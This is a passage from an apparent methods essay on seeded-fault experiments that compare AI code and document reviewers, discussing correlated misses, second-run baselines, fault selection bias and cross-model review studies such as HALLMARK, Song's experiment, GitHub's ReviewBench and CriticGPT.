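### The mix of faults changes the correlation

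If two checkers miss the same faults because those faults are hard, the measured correlation between their misses depends on which faults the experimenter plants. The next table shows two checkers that each miss easy faults with probability 0.1 and hard ones with probability 0.7. Only the mix of easy and hard faults changes from row to row.

| Planted faults | Missed by one checker | Missed by both | Phi correlation | Added catch rate |
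|---|---|---|---|---|
| All easy | 10% | 1% | 0 | 90% |
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 22% | 10.6% | 0.34 | 52% |
| Half easy, half hard | 40% | 25% | 0.38 | 37.5% |
| All hard | 70% | 49% | 0 | 30% |

An experimenter who planted only easy faults would report that the checkers miss faults independently and that the second catches nearly everything the first misses. With an even mix of easy and hard faults, the same checkers appear to share a weakness. The correlation is zero both in the row where the second checker adds the most and in the row where it adds the least.

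The correlation between two checkers' misses on one set of faults may not hold for another. If the planted faults are easier or more uniform than natural ones, the measured added catch rate will probably be too high. Experimenters should report results for each type of fault, so that readers can recalculate the overall results for the mix of faults they expect in their own work.

### Hard faults and shared blind spots

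A blind spot is a fault that a checker misses but other competent reviewers find easily. When both checkers miss a fault, the remedy depends on whether it is a shared blind spot or a hard fault. A person or an ordinary software tool may catch a shared blind spot at once, whereas a hard fault may need more time or information.

Repeated runs help to tell them apart. Suppose that each checker reviews the same artifacts ten times, always in a fresh session, and that three faults produce these results:

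| Checker A missed it in | Checker B missed it in | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 runs of 10 | 5 runs of 10 | Luck, so another run of either checker may well catch it |
| 10 runs of 10 | 0 runs of 10 | A weakness of A that B makes up for |
| 10 runs of 10 | 10 runs of 10 | A hard fault or a shared blind spot |

With one run of each checker, all three faults could end up as joint escapes except the one that B never misses.

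An AI checker can repeat many of its errors when it is run again. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had AI models decide whether a research report or a coding session met one stated requirement. They ran an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, nine times on a sample of the coding decisions. It was wrong more often than right on about 20% of them. On those decisions, a single run had only about a one in ten chance of being right, so running the model again would correct few of the errors.

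However, explaining why both checkers miss a fault every time requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from their own runs. Kohli's measure, disagreement among people, explained little of the correlation between the judges' errors or of their lost accuracy. Nine independent judges with the same error rates at each level of difficulty would have reached a majority accuracy of about 94%, but the real panel reached 72%. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer scale. If human disagreement is a fair measure of difficulty, this suggests that the judges share blind spots.

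Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the small open models were wrong. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the average correlation among the leading judges, which went from 0.465 to 0.467. But this was a weak test, because the small models' errors had almost no correlation with the leading models' errors. They were a poor guide to what the leading models find hard, so adjusting for them could hardly have changed the result.

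In a seeded-fault experiment, human reviewers are probably the best standard for judging whether the checkers share a blind spot or the faults they both missed are hard for everyone. The experimenter can mix a few dozen faults that both checkers missed with faults that they caught, and give them to reviewers who don't know which is which. If the reviewers find the missed faults about as quickly as the caught ones, the checkers probably share a blind spot. If the reviewers struggle with the missed faults too, those faults are probably hard for everyone.

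### Thirty false citations

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), the closest of these studies to a seeded-fault experiment, tests whether models can recognise false citations. The researchers gave models one bibliographic entry at a time and asked whether it described a real publication. The public development set has 513 valid entries and 606 false ones, most of which the researchers made by changing a real citation, for example by swapping its authors for those of another paper.

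Detection depended on how the false citation was made:

| Source of the false citation | Number | Caught by Qwen3-235B | Caught by DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a real citation | 410 | 87% | 94% |
| Invented or mixed details, from a template | 60 | 92% | 100% |
| Found in published papers | 46 | 98% | 94% |
| Written by a language model | 90 | 73% | 72% |
| All false citations | 606 | 86% | 91% |

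Qwen missed about 85 of the 606 citations and DeepSeek missed about 54. If their misses were independent, they would have had about 8 in common, but they had 30. The correlation between their misses is about 0.37.

Differences in difficulty explain some of the 30 joint escapes. Calculating the number expected by chance separately for each row and adding the results raises it only from 8 to about 10. Grouping the citations by type of fault explains more. The published detection rates imply that 67 citations had swapped authors, of which Qwen missed 32 and DeepSeek 19, so about 9 joint escapes would be expected by chance in that group. Grouping all 606 citations this way would therefore leave fewer than 20 of the 30 to explain, and finer groups might leave fewer still. An experimenter who finds more joint escapes than expected by chance should state which differences in difficulty the calculation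 allowed for.

The mix of faults also has a large effect on how often both models miss the same citation. If their misses were independent within each row of the table, both would miss about 7.5% of the citations written by a language model but less than 1% of the altered real ones.

DeepSeek flagged about 55 of the 85 false citations that Qwen missed, an added catch rate of 65%. Much of that apparent gain comes from how often DeepSeek flags citations of any kind, since it also flagged 70% of all the valid ones. The published totals imply that Qwen accepted about 240 valid citations and that DeepSeek wrongly flagged about 116 of those, or 48%, which is only about 17 percentage points below its added catch rate.

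Some models in *HALLMARK* did have very different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 94% of the citations with swapped authors, while GPT-5.1 caught 45%. Claude also wrongly flagged only 15% of valid citations, compared with 41% for GPT-5.1. Claude would be a valuable second checker after GPT-5.1 for this type of fault, though mainly because it is much better at catching such faults.

### Why some studies find little overlap

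The most encouraging evidence for a second model comes from Peng and colleagues, who compared the errors of three strong models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) on 2,458 decisions about research reports and coding sessions. On average, two models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% for the reports and 20.6% for the coding sessions. Peng and colleagues conclude that errors depend more on the individual model than on how hard the requirement is to check.

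An overlap of 16% isn't directly comparable with a correlation of 0.56. Peng and colleagues don't define the overlap, but if it is the Jaccard overlap, calculated on errors instead of catches, the results can be put on the same scales. The missing values in this table are rough calculations from each study's average error rates:

| Study and models | Average error rate | Error correlation | Overlap of errors | One model's errors that the other gets right |
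|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges | 32% | 0.39 | 42% | 41% |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 8% | 0.56 | 42% | 40% |
| *HALLMARK*, Qwen and DeepSeek on false citations | 11% | 0.37 | 28% | 65% of Qwen's, 44% of DeepSeek's |
| Peng and colleagues, research reports | 7% | 0.22 | 16% | 72% |
| Peng and colleagues, coding sessions | 13% | 0.24 | 21% | 66% |

The models in Peng's study share fewer errors than the others, but they don't err independently. When errors are rare, two independent models hardly ever make the same one, so chance would produce an overlap of only about 4% for the reports and 7% for the coding sessions. The actual overlaps are three to four times as large. If the study's "overlap" instead means the share of one model's errors that the other also makes, the correlations would be about 0.09, which is close to independence.

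Better labels may explain part of the difference from the other studies. Two groups of people separately labelled each of Peng's decisions and then settled their disagreements, which should leave fewer wrong labels for good models to "miss" together. The tasks also differ greatly, and choosing between two answers is much more a matter of taste than checking whether a report contains a required figure.

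Overlap also depends on the direction of the errors. In the coding sessions, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, rejecting things that met the requirement, while the other two models tended to be too lenient, accepting things that didn't. A wrongful rejection and a wrongful acceptance can never be the same error, so pairing a strict model with a lenient one keeps the overlap low. In a seeded-fault experiment, only wrongful acceptances are escapes, and two lenient models such as Gemini and Claude could share more of those than the overall overlap figure suggests. The overlap should therefore cover escapes only, with shared false alarms counted separately on the clean controls.

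## A second model compared with a second run and a stronger model

In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 caught 29 of the 94 faults that a fresh session of the original model had missed. This could be because any second review is another chance to catch the same faults, because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, or because a different model notices different things. A buyer who knew the reason could decide whether to run the first checker twice, replace it with a stronger one, or use both.

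### The comparison each explanation needs

Call the first checker A and the second B. Each explanation has its own test:

| Explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Another attempt | Two runs of A against one run of A |
| A more capable model | Two runs of B against two runs of A |
| A different model | One run of each against the better of two As and two Bs |

The first comparison gives the second-run baseline. The second run has to be a fresh session with the same prompt and no access to the first report, so that it is simply another attempt.

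The last comparison is strict because a mixed pair should usually beat the weaker of the two unmixed pairs. If it doesn't also beat the stronger pair, the buyer would do as well by running the better checker twice.

If models A and B catch about the same share of faults when working alone, a gain from mixing them can't be due to B being better. To study capability, an experimenter can compare models from one family. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) does this with three Claude 5.5 models that review proposed fixes to Django, a widely used web framework. Only the model and its effort setting change.

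The result also depends on whether the experimenter holds the number of calls or the cost equal. Holding calls equal means comparing one review by B with one more review by A, while holding cost equal means comparing it with as many more reviews by A as the same money would buy.

Take the checker from the previous section that misses easy faults with probability 0.1 and hard ones with probability 0.7, and give it 100 faults of each kind. One run misses 80 of the 200. Suppose that B would catch 40 of those 80 but costs three times as much per review:

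| Added after A's first run | Cost, in reviews by A | Caught of the 80 misses |
|---|---|---|
| One run of B | 3 | 40 |
| One more run of A | 1 | 30 |
| Three more runs of A | 3 | 56 |

B wins at equal calls and loses at equal cost. But suppose A always misses the same 70 hard faults and catches each of the other 30 only some of the time. Its first run could still miss 80 faults on average, but three more runs would catch about ten more at most, and B would win both comparisons. A single run of A can't show which case holds, so the experimenter has to run it several times. The cost should also include the time people spend on false alarms, since three more runs may each raise their own.

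### Song's ten conditions

Song had one model, Claude Opus 4.6 according to the run logs, write the 30 artifacts and then plant the 150 errors in separate sessions. Each artifact received one error of each of five types: a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, mishandled context, poor recoverability and missing functionality. Thirty errors were critical, 60 were major and 60 were minor.

Four models then reviewed the artifacts under ten conditions, three times each, which makes 900 sessions. Some reviewers saw only the artifact, and others also saw the request that had produced it. These are the average results per review:

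| Reviewer | Session and information | Planted errors matched | Share of reports that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fresh session, request and artifact | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fresh session, artifact only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and artifact | 20.0% | 35.1% |
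| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact only | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and artifact | 24.9% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact only | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Request and artifact | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact only | 39.8% | 27.5% |

Song's main score is F1, which combines the last two columns and is high only if both are. GPT-5.4 scored about 32 out of 100 in both its conditions, which was not significantly different from the 28.6 Claude scored in a fresh session with only the artifact. Of the nine other conditions, only Claude's second review in the original conversation, which scored 21.7, differed significantly from that fresh session.

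GPT-5.4 matched about 40% of the planted errors per review and Claude about 27%. This difference matters for a second checker, but most of it disappears in the F1 score because more of GPT-5.4's reports matched no planted error. Some of those reports may have correctly identified natural faults.

The second review in the original conversation shows why the baseline needs a fresh session. Claude was prompted there to check everything again and to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned. This instruction may have lowered the number of errors the second review matched, but the two reviews combined also did poorly, matching 53 errors in the first run against 64 for two fresh sessions. An experimenter who used the weaker pair as the baseline would overestimate what the second model adds.

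### Two Claude reviews, two GPT reviews, or one of each

Here are the main counts again, from the first run of Claude in a fresh session and of GPT-5.4, both with the artifact only. The last column shows what would be expected if the two had missed errors independently:

| Planted errors | Actual | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both | 35 | 24 |
| Caught by Claude only | 21 | 32 |
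| Caught by GPT-5.4 only | 29 | 40 |
| Caught by neither | 65 | 54 |

The two models shared about 11 more misses than chance would produce (phi = 0.31), so their misses were not independent. That alone doesn't make GPT-5.4 a poor second checker, because a second run of Claude might share even more misses with the first.

It did. Song compared three kinds of pair, always with two review calls:

| Reviews | Planted errors matched |
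|---|---|
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 |
| Two by GPT-5.4, on 29 artifacts | 76 of 145 |
| One by each, on the same 29 artifacts | 82 of 145 |

Claude's first run matched 56 of the 150 planted errors. Its second run added 8 of the remaining 94, an added catch rate of 9%, while GPT-5.4 added 29, or 31%. The difference of 21 errors is 14 percentage points when measured against all 150 planted errors (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0), and it remains significant after a correction for testing several pairs.

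The gap also held when Song combined the three runs of each model in other ways. Every mixed pair matched more errors (67 to 85) than any Claude pair (45 to 64). If the records are sound, another run of Claude would have provided only a small part of what GPT-5.4 added.

It is much harder to tell whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was a better model or because it was a different one. A single GPT-5.4 review matched 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. When it also saw the request, GPT-5.4 matched more errors of each of the five types than the fresh Claude session did, which looks more like general ability than a particular ability to find what Claude misses. A buyer could reasonably conclude that two GPT-5.4 reviews and no Claude review would be the better purchase.

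The mixed pair found only six more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, a difference of 4.1 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 2.1 points worse to 10.3 points better, so the mixed pair may have no advantage or a substantial one. The comparison leaves out one artifact because a session failed.

There is weak evidence that the difference between the models matters. If Claude were merely a weaker version of GPT-5.4, replacing one of the two GPT-5.4 reviews with a Claude review should have lowered the total number of errors found, but the total rose by six. However, the Claude run in that pair was by far the best of the three, and with a more typical run the total might not have risen.

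Song's data could support a better test. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 29.3% of the errors when it saw only the artifact, close to Claude's 27.1%. If a Claude review and a Gemini review together found more errors than two reviews from either model, greater capability would be an unlikely explanation. Song doesn't report results for those pairs.

A different model is not necessarily a good reviewer. Findings from the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash overlapped less with Claude's than GPT-5.4's did (36.5% against 46.1% on average), but Flash also matched fewer errors than Claude. A different model also raises its own false alarms. Song sorted the unmatched reports from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models by keyword and attributed 187 of 1,995 to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the artifact did not exist.

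Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total for Claude and GPT-5.4 from 85 errors to 87, so it caught only two of the 65 that the others had missed. Song gives no figure for a third review by Claude or GPT-5.4, which might have caught as many.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The Claude results are the least reliable part of the study. Song collected all 360 Claude sessions for earlier preprints, before running the other models, and the records contain no raw model output. A Claude session transcribed the reviews into files, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. For one run of reviews in the original conversation, 92% of the descriptions also appear word for word in the program that wrote the files. Song excluded that run and describes the other Claude records, which the main comparison depends on, as unverified.

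Matches fell from 56 in the first of the three fresh-session runs to 29 in the third. If every session had worked the same way and each error had been matched or missed independently, the count would typically vary by about five from run to run. The true variation may be larger because errors in the same artifact share a session, but the fall still suggests that something besides luck changed. The records don't include the prompts those sessions received.

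Song found most of these problems by auditing all 900 records before the final analysis, and publishes them. In the same audit, Song removed 14 failed sessions by the other models, mostly Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five had timed out or crashed, and nine had produced unreadable output. With these sessions removed, the results measure how well a review works when the call succeeds. A buyer also pays for the failures, but counting them as reviews that found nothing changes little for GPT-5.4, whose F1 falls from 32.3 to 30.9 with the request and from 32.1 to 31.8 without it.

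The comparison of pairs has two other weaknesses. If the unaudited matcher missed different errors in each Claude run, the second run may have added more than eight errors. The same number of calls may also cost different amounts. Song recorded the amount of text processed only for the Gemini models, so nobody can calculate how many Claude reviews would have cost the same as one GPT-5.4 review.

Song also checked the main result on published data from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of errors in AI answers. GPT-4 and Llama 2 had written 900 answers, of which 649 were wrong, and each model had judged its own answers. The share of wrong answers caught rose by 0.5 percentage points (interval −1.2 to +2.2) when a judgement by Claude 3 Opus replaced one of a model's own two.

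The small gain is notable because these are natural errors. But the models date from early 2024, and the two judgements by the same model differed only in the wording of the prompt, so they were not a second run in the usual sense. Mixing raised the catch rate for GPT-4's answers and lowered it for Llama's, and the false-alarm rate always moved in the same direction as the catch rate. This pattern would also appear if Claude 3 Opus were merely more or less inclined to reject an answer. Two Claude judgements also did not consistently do worse than the mixed pair. Song concludes that the check neither confirms nor contradicts the main result.

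A smaller test, on analyses of 12 news articles, was more encouraging. Claude and GPT-5.4 looked for 43 known errors in the analyses. Three runs of GPT-5.4 caught 33 of them, and adding three runs of Claude brought the total to 37. The test did not include another three runs of GPT-5.4, so it doesn't show how many of the four extra errors those runs would have caught.

### Claude did better on code and GPT on tutorials

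The overall figures conceal a reversal between types of artifact. These are the average F1 scores, out of 100:

| Artifacts | Claude, fresh session | GPT-5.4, artifact only | GPT-5.4, with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7 | 29.8 | 37.2 |
| Tutorials | 24.5 | 40.7 | 42.1 |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7 | 25.8 | 15.4 |

On code, Claude leads GPT-5.4 with the request because Claude made fewer unmatched reports. GPT-5.4 matched slightly more of the planted errors, 40.0% against 36.7%. If some of GPT-5.4's unmatched reports identified natural faults, Claude's lead could disappear.

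The result for the tutorials looks firmer, because all six conditions with another company's model scored higher than all four Claude conditions. The matcher's trouble with English reports on prose may explain a little of the gap. But only Claude's fresh sessions with the artifact alone produced many English reviews, at least in the first run, and Claude also did badly on tutorials in its other conditions.

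With ten artifacts of each type and no error margins, the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, the best second checker for documentation may be a poor choice for code, and experimenters should report the pairs separately for each type of artifact. Song suggests that Claude checks its own code with the same understanding of programming patterns it used to write it, and that other models bring different expectations to documents. The experiment can't test either idea, because Claude wrote all the artifacts.

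### GitHub's comparison at equal cost

GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, much newer models than those in Song's experiment, at a fixed cost of $3 per review, Help Net Security reported in December 2026. The pair caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%, so the pair missed about one-eighth fewer of these bugs. Song's mixed pair did not clearly beat the best single-model setup.

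The size of that gain is uncertain. Help Net Security gives neither the number of critical bugs nor an error margin. If there were 200 critical bugs, the difference would be about ten bugs, which could easily be luck. GitHub also used this benchmark, ReviewBench, to develop its product, so it may have tuned some setups to these bugs.

Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes how GitHub collected the bugs. The 219 code changes come from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages. GitHub gathered possible bugs from human reviewers, later changes to the code, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged duplicates and assessed each one against a common set of criteria.

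This is better than pooling only the tested models' findings, because human reviewers and later changes can reveal bugs that every AI model missed. But the bugs contributed by AI models could favour a mixed pair. Suppose one contributor came from OpenAI's model family and another from Anthropic's. Each would add some bugs that models in its own family find easily and the other family tends to miss. A pair with one model from each family would catch more of those bugs than either model alone, and part of its advantage would come from how the list was compiled. Help Net Security does not say which models contributed.

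GitHub also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI code review as part of Copilot and offers the Lite and Balanced tiers with its Pro, Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans (GitHub, 2026). An independent test would be stronger evidence, though GitHub's interest doesn't make the figures wrong.

GitHub's product tiers can't show what a second model adds, because several things change from one tier to the next. According to Help Net Security, GitHub estimates the following:

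| Tier | Reviewers | How Copilot filters the findings | Issues caught | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | Another AI reviewer checks them | 61% | $1.18 |
| Max | 8, from three models | Another AI reviewer checks and combines them | 67% | $7.90 |

GitHub also tested Max on different code changes from the other two, using 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. Even if the percentages were comparable, an equal-cost comparison would have to set one Max review against the combined findings of about 40 Lite reviews, which together cost the same.

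A product can lose the benefit of a second model when it combines the reports. Copilot's Lite tier publishes a finding only if enough reviewers report it, so a bug that only one reviewer spotted may never reach the programmer. Voting removes many false alarms, but it can also remove unique catches, which are the reason for adding a different model. The experimenter should therefore count catches both in the separate reports and after filtering.

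Repeated runs may improve recall even at a lower total cost. In an earlier production test of the Lite tier, GitHub replaced a single reviewer with several independent runs combined into one review. Help Net Security reports that recall rose by 13.6% and cost fell by 8%, so the individual runs must have been cheaper than the one they replaced. GitHub measured recall indirectly, by how much extra human review was still needed, and the runs may not all have used the same model.

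A stronger model can also be an alternative to a second one. GitHub's Rubber Duck feature has GPT-5.4 criticise a Claude model's work in progress. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026), GitHub's researchers say that Claude Sonnet with this reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus on a set of programming tasks. Opus alone still did better than the pair. The article doesn't compare prices, so it doesn't show whether the pair is worth buying. It also gives no result for Sonnet with a second Sonnet as the critic, which might have closed some of the same gap.

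### Catching errors and improving the output

GitHub's figure for Rubber Duck counts solved tasks instead of caught errors. The two counts can differ because a reviewer that changes the work can also damage it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*.

The experiment used 116 medium or hard programming problems, each with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (in OpenAI's Codex tool) each wrote a solution to every problem. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the solution but could not run the code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

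| Writer | Reviewer | Passed, of 116 | Fixed | Broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 83 | | | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | none | 106 | | | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Each model also reviewed its own work, which provides a baseline similar to a second run. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts raised the number of passing programs by 21, while GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts raised it by 15. Only the difference of six can be credited to using Claude as the reviewer, and with 116 tasks a gap that small could well be luck.

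Those six don't show that a different model is better either, because Claude was also the stronger programmer. As a rough check from the table, 200 programs passed when the other model reviewed them (104 and 96), compared with 204 when each model reviewed its own (98 and 106). Each model wrote and reviewed equally often in both totals, so overall ability largely cancels out, and I see no sign that having the other model review helped.

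Xiang and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the effect of who reviews whom from the effect of each model's capability. The most economical choice in their test was to have the stronger model, Claude, write the code without a review. This passed two more tasks than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost.

The last two rows of the table show that a reviewer can catch errors without improving the output overall. Claude had failed ten tasks, and Claude and GPT-5.5 each fixed three of them as reviewers. But Claude also broke three working programs, which left the total number of working programs unchanged, while GPT-5.5 broke 13, which reduced the total by ten. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed the hidden tests.

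The prompt may be part of the cause, because it gave the reviewer no separate step for deciding whether a change was necessary. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking for that decision first. They tested only this one pair of models, on short programs from programming contests.

In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang says, "You always want a more capable model to review your work". This is sensible advice if the reviewer can rewrite the work unchecked, but it may be too strict for a checker that only reports problems. In Song's experiment, Claude was the weaker reviewer but still caught 21 of the 86 errors that GPT-5.4 had missed. If somebody confirms each report before changing anything, a weaker checker can catch additional errors without breaking what already works, although it also adds false alarms.

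A small, informal test from August 2026 found the opposite combination, with more bugs caught but no better output. The blogger clementzach had two inexpensive models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, write short programs and review both their own and each other's. After adjustment for which model wrote the code and which reviewed it, the odds of detecting a real bug were about a third lower when a model reviewed its own code. Because both models took both roles, this design is better than Song's at separating the effect of a different model from that of a more capable one. But the share of programs that were wrong at the end hardly changed, because the reviews seldom fixed a failing program or broke a working one.

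To learn how the reviews affect the output, an experimenter should therefore have the person or model that would normally act on the reports make the changes, then test every artifact again, including the clean controls. The experimenter then has to adjust the results for how often real work is faulty. GPT-5.5 fixed 30% of Claude's failed programs and broke 12% of the working ones. Only ten of Claude's 116 programs had failed, so the review did more harm than good. If half had failed, the same rates would have produced about 17 fixes and seven breakages, and GPT-5.5 would have looked like a useful second checker.

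## How the writing and selection of faults can favour one checker

Running the first checker on the planted faults and keeping only the ones it misses can make the second checker look better than it is, even if the second is an identical copy of the first. An experimenter might select faults this way to avoid wasting money on easy ones, since the first checker catches nearly all of those and leaves little for the second to do.

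### Keeping only what one checker missed

Suppose a checker has a 0.6 probability of catching any given fault each time it runs. The experimenter plants 1,000 faults, runs the checker once and keeps the 400 or so that it misses. An identical copy then reviews those 400 and catches about 240. The results show about 240 unique catches for the copy and none for the first checker, but the first checker would also have caught about 240 of the 400 on a second run.

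Something similar happened in *Adversarial QA*-style reading tests, where people write questions and keep only those that a particular model gets wrong. *Beat the AI* (2020) reports that the language model BERT, which necessarily scored zero on the questions selected against it, answered 19.7% of them exactly right after retraining on the same data with different random seeds. Some of the original failures were therefore due to chance, but the 19.7% isn't a second-run baseline, because retraining changes a model more than a fresh session does.

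Fresh runs of both checkers after the selection solve the problem in the first example, since each would catch about 60% of the 400 faults. They don't solve it when the checkers have different strengths. Suppose that checker A catches half of the faults with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, and that B has the opposite strengths. Both catch 70% overall. The experimenter again plants 1,000 faults and keeps those that A misses once:

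| Faults | Planted | Kept | A catches on a fresh run | B catches on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier for A | 500 | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| Easier for B | 500 | 250 | 125 | 225 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 170 (57%) | 250 (83%) |

Two equally good checkers now appear to be 26 or 27 percentage points apart because five-sixths of the remaining faults are the kind B is better at finding.

These figures are still useful to somebody who already uses A. They show that B would catch 83% of the faults A missed and that a second run of A would catch 57%. The mistake is to treat them as the checkers' general ability, or to treat the 300 faults as an ordinary list and calculate new added catch rates from it. The second mistake gives these results:

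| First checker | Added review | Added catch rate, all 1,000 faults | Added catch rate, the 300 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 83% | 88% |
| A | A again | 57% | 52% |
| B | A | 83% | 70% |
| B | B again | 57% | 70% |

On the full list of faults, following one checker with the other beats running the first one twice, by the same margin whichever checker goes first. On the selected list, adding B after A looks even more valuable, but adding A after B looks no better than running B again.

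In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this kind of unfairness with real models. Their filter trains simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of each question and discards the questions that the classifiers usually get right. They tested it with 18 older language models on four sets of questions. A model nearly always fell in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter used its own representations. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model's representations the filter used.

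The filter also kept more of the questions on which human annotators disagreed. In a seeded-fault experiment, selecting on misses can similarly raise the share of planted changes that aren't errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planted changes are harmless, and a good checker accepts all 20 and catches 90% of the other 980. Selecting the changes it accepted leaves 98 real faults and 20 harmless changes, so the harmless share rises from 2% to 17%. The experimenter should therefore confirm that the planted changes are errors before selecting any.

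### OpenAI's inserted bugs

OpenAI used this kind of selection to make bugs harder to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to test each bug on a critic model and confirm that the model missed it in at least one of three attempts.

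The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs still became harder for both people and models to find. They also replaced the contractors' critic twice, so much of the training data was difficult for ChatGPT, and much was difficult for an early version of CriticGPT. The researchers used most of the inserted bugs for training and kept some for testing.

Keeping only the faults that a checker misses at least once in three attempts can distort a comparison almost as much as keeping only those it misses on a single attempt. In the example with checkers A and B, the three-attempt rule would keep 88% of the faults that A catches half the time and only 27% of those it catches nine times in ten. On fresh runs, A would then score 59% and B 81%, compared with 57% and 83% under the stricter single-attempt rule.

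In OpenAI's comparison of models with human reviewers, the selection of bugs probably put the models at a disadvantage, but ChatGPT and CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. Comparing ChatGPT with CriticGPT is harder, because the contractors had selected bugs that were difficult for versions of both models to catch, and CriticGPT had trained on bugs made in the same way as the test bugs.

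A second set of bugs came from programming answers in which ChatGPT had made a mistake on its own, and a human rater had given the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These natural bugs were less severe on average than the first set and easier for people to find, partly because a person had already caught every one of them, which is another selection effect.

CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on the natural bugs. A version without CriticGPT's final search step, which generates and ranks many possible comments, could even be less thorough than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues say this was because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, though they also mention that it was more cautious and had less training. They judged critiques on the inserted bugs by whether they included the bug, and critiques on the natural bugs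 by how comprehensive they were. Testing on inserted bugs alone would have made that version look better than it was.

The researchers also trained models to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models struggled, so the contractors' edits probably left no obvious traces. Larger models did better, but they may have recognised the bugs themselves rather than traces of editing. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Those catches are unlikely to have depended on signs of tampering.

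Later experiments have used parts of this design. McAleese and colleagues suggested having models insert the bugs, which might produce errors closer to those models usually make, and Song used a model to plant errors in a 2026 experiment. In a test of design documents the same year, Farrag also selected some faults because reviewers had missed them, but only to make sure that finding them required the earlier conversation. Nearly all of these faults escaped both review methods, largely because of how they were selected.

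### The model that plants the faults

The planting model may favour a checker from its own family because it can plant only errors it can identify. In the online shop's function, a model that hasn't opened the file that defines totals in cents won't plant a fault by removing the division by 100. If a checker from the same family also tends to overlook that file, the list will lack a fault that would have exposed this weakness.

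The planting model can also put a related checker at a disadvantage. Asked for subtle faults, it may choose changes that it would find hard to notice itself, and the related checker may find them equally hard. The planting model's mistakes can also help the related checker. If the model plants a harmless change that it wrongly believes is an error, a checker with the same false belief will flag it and be credited with a catch, while a better-informed checker will correctly accept it.

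Reasoning alone can't settle which effect is larger, and direct evidence is scarce. Song's experiment can't separate the two effects because Claude planted all 150 errors, in artifacts it also wrote. Claude's lower catch rate could come from a blind spot shared with the planter or from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. *HALLMARK*'s false citations came from several sources, but its results by source don't test whether a model does better or worse on faults from its own family.

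A better experiment would have a model from each checker's family plant faults in the same artifacts. These invented results show what to look for:

| Faults planted by | Caught by A | Caught by B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from A's family | 72% | 64% | 8 points |
| A model from B's family | 60% | 66% | −6 points |
| Both, in equal numbers | 66% | 65% | 1 point |

Each checker does relatively better on faults from its own family. Using only the first list would exaggerate A's lead by seven points. If each checker did relatively worse on its own family's faults, the signs would be reversed. The comparison accounts for one planter making harder faults than the other, because both checkers review every fault.

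Measuring such an effect takes many faults. If each fault author planted 100 and the checkers gave different results on 40% of them, the margin of error on the seven points would be about nine points either way. It could be wider if some faults share an artifact. A small experiment can report the results by fault author, but it probably can't show that the fault author had no effect.

### The model that wrote the artifact

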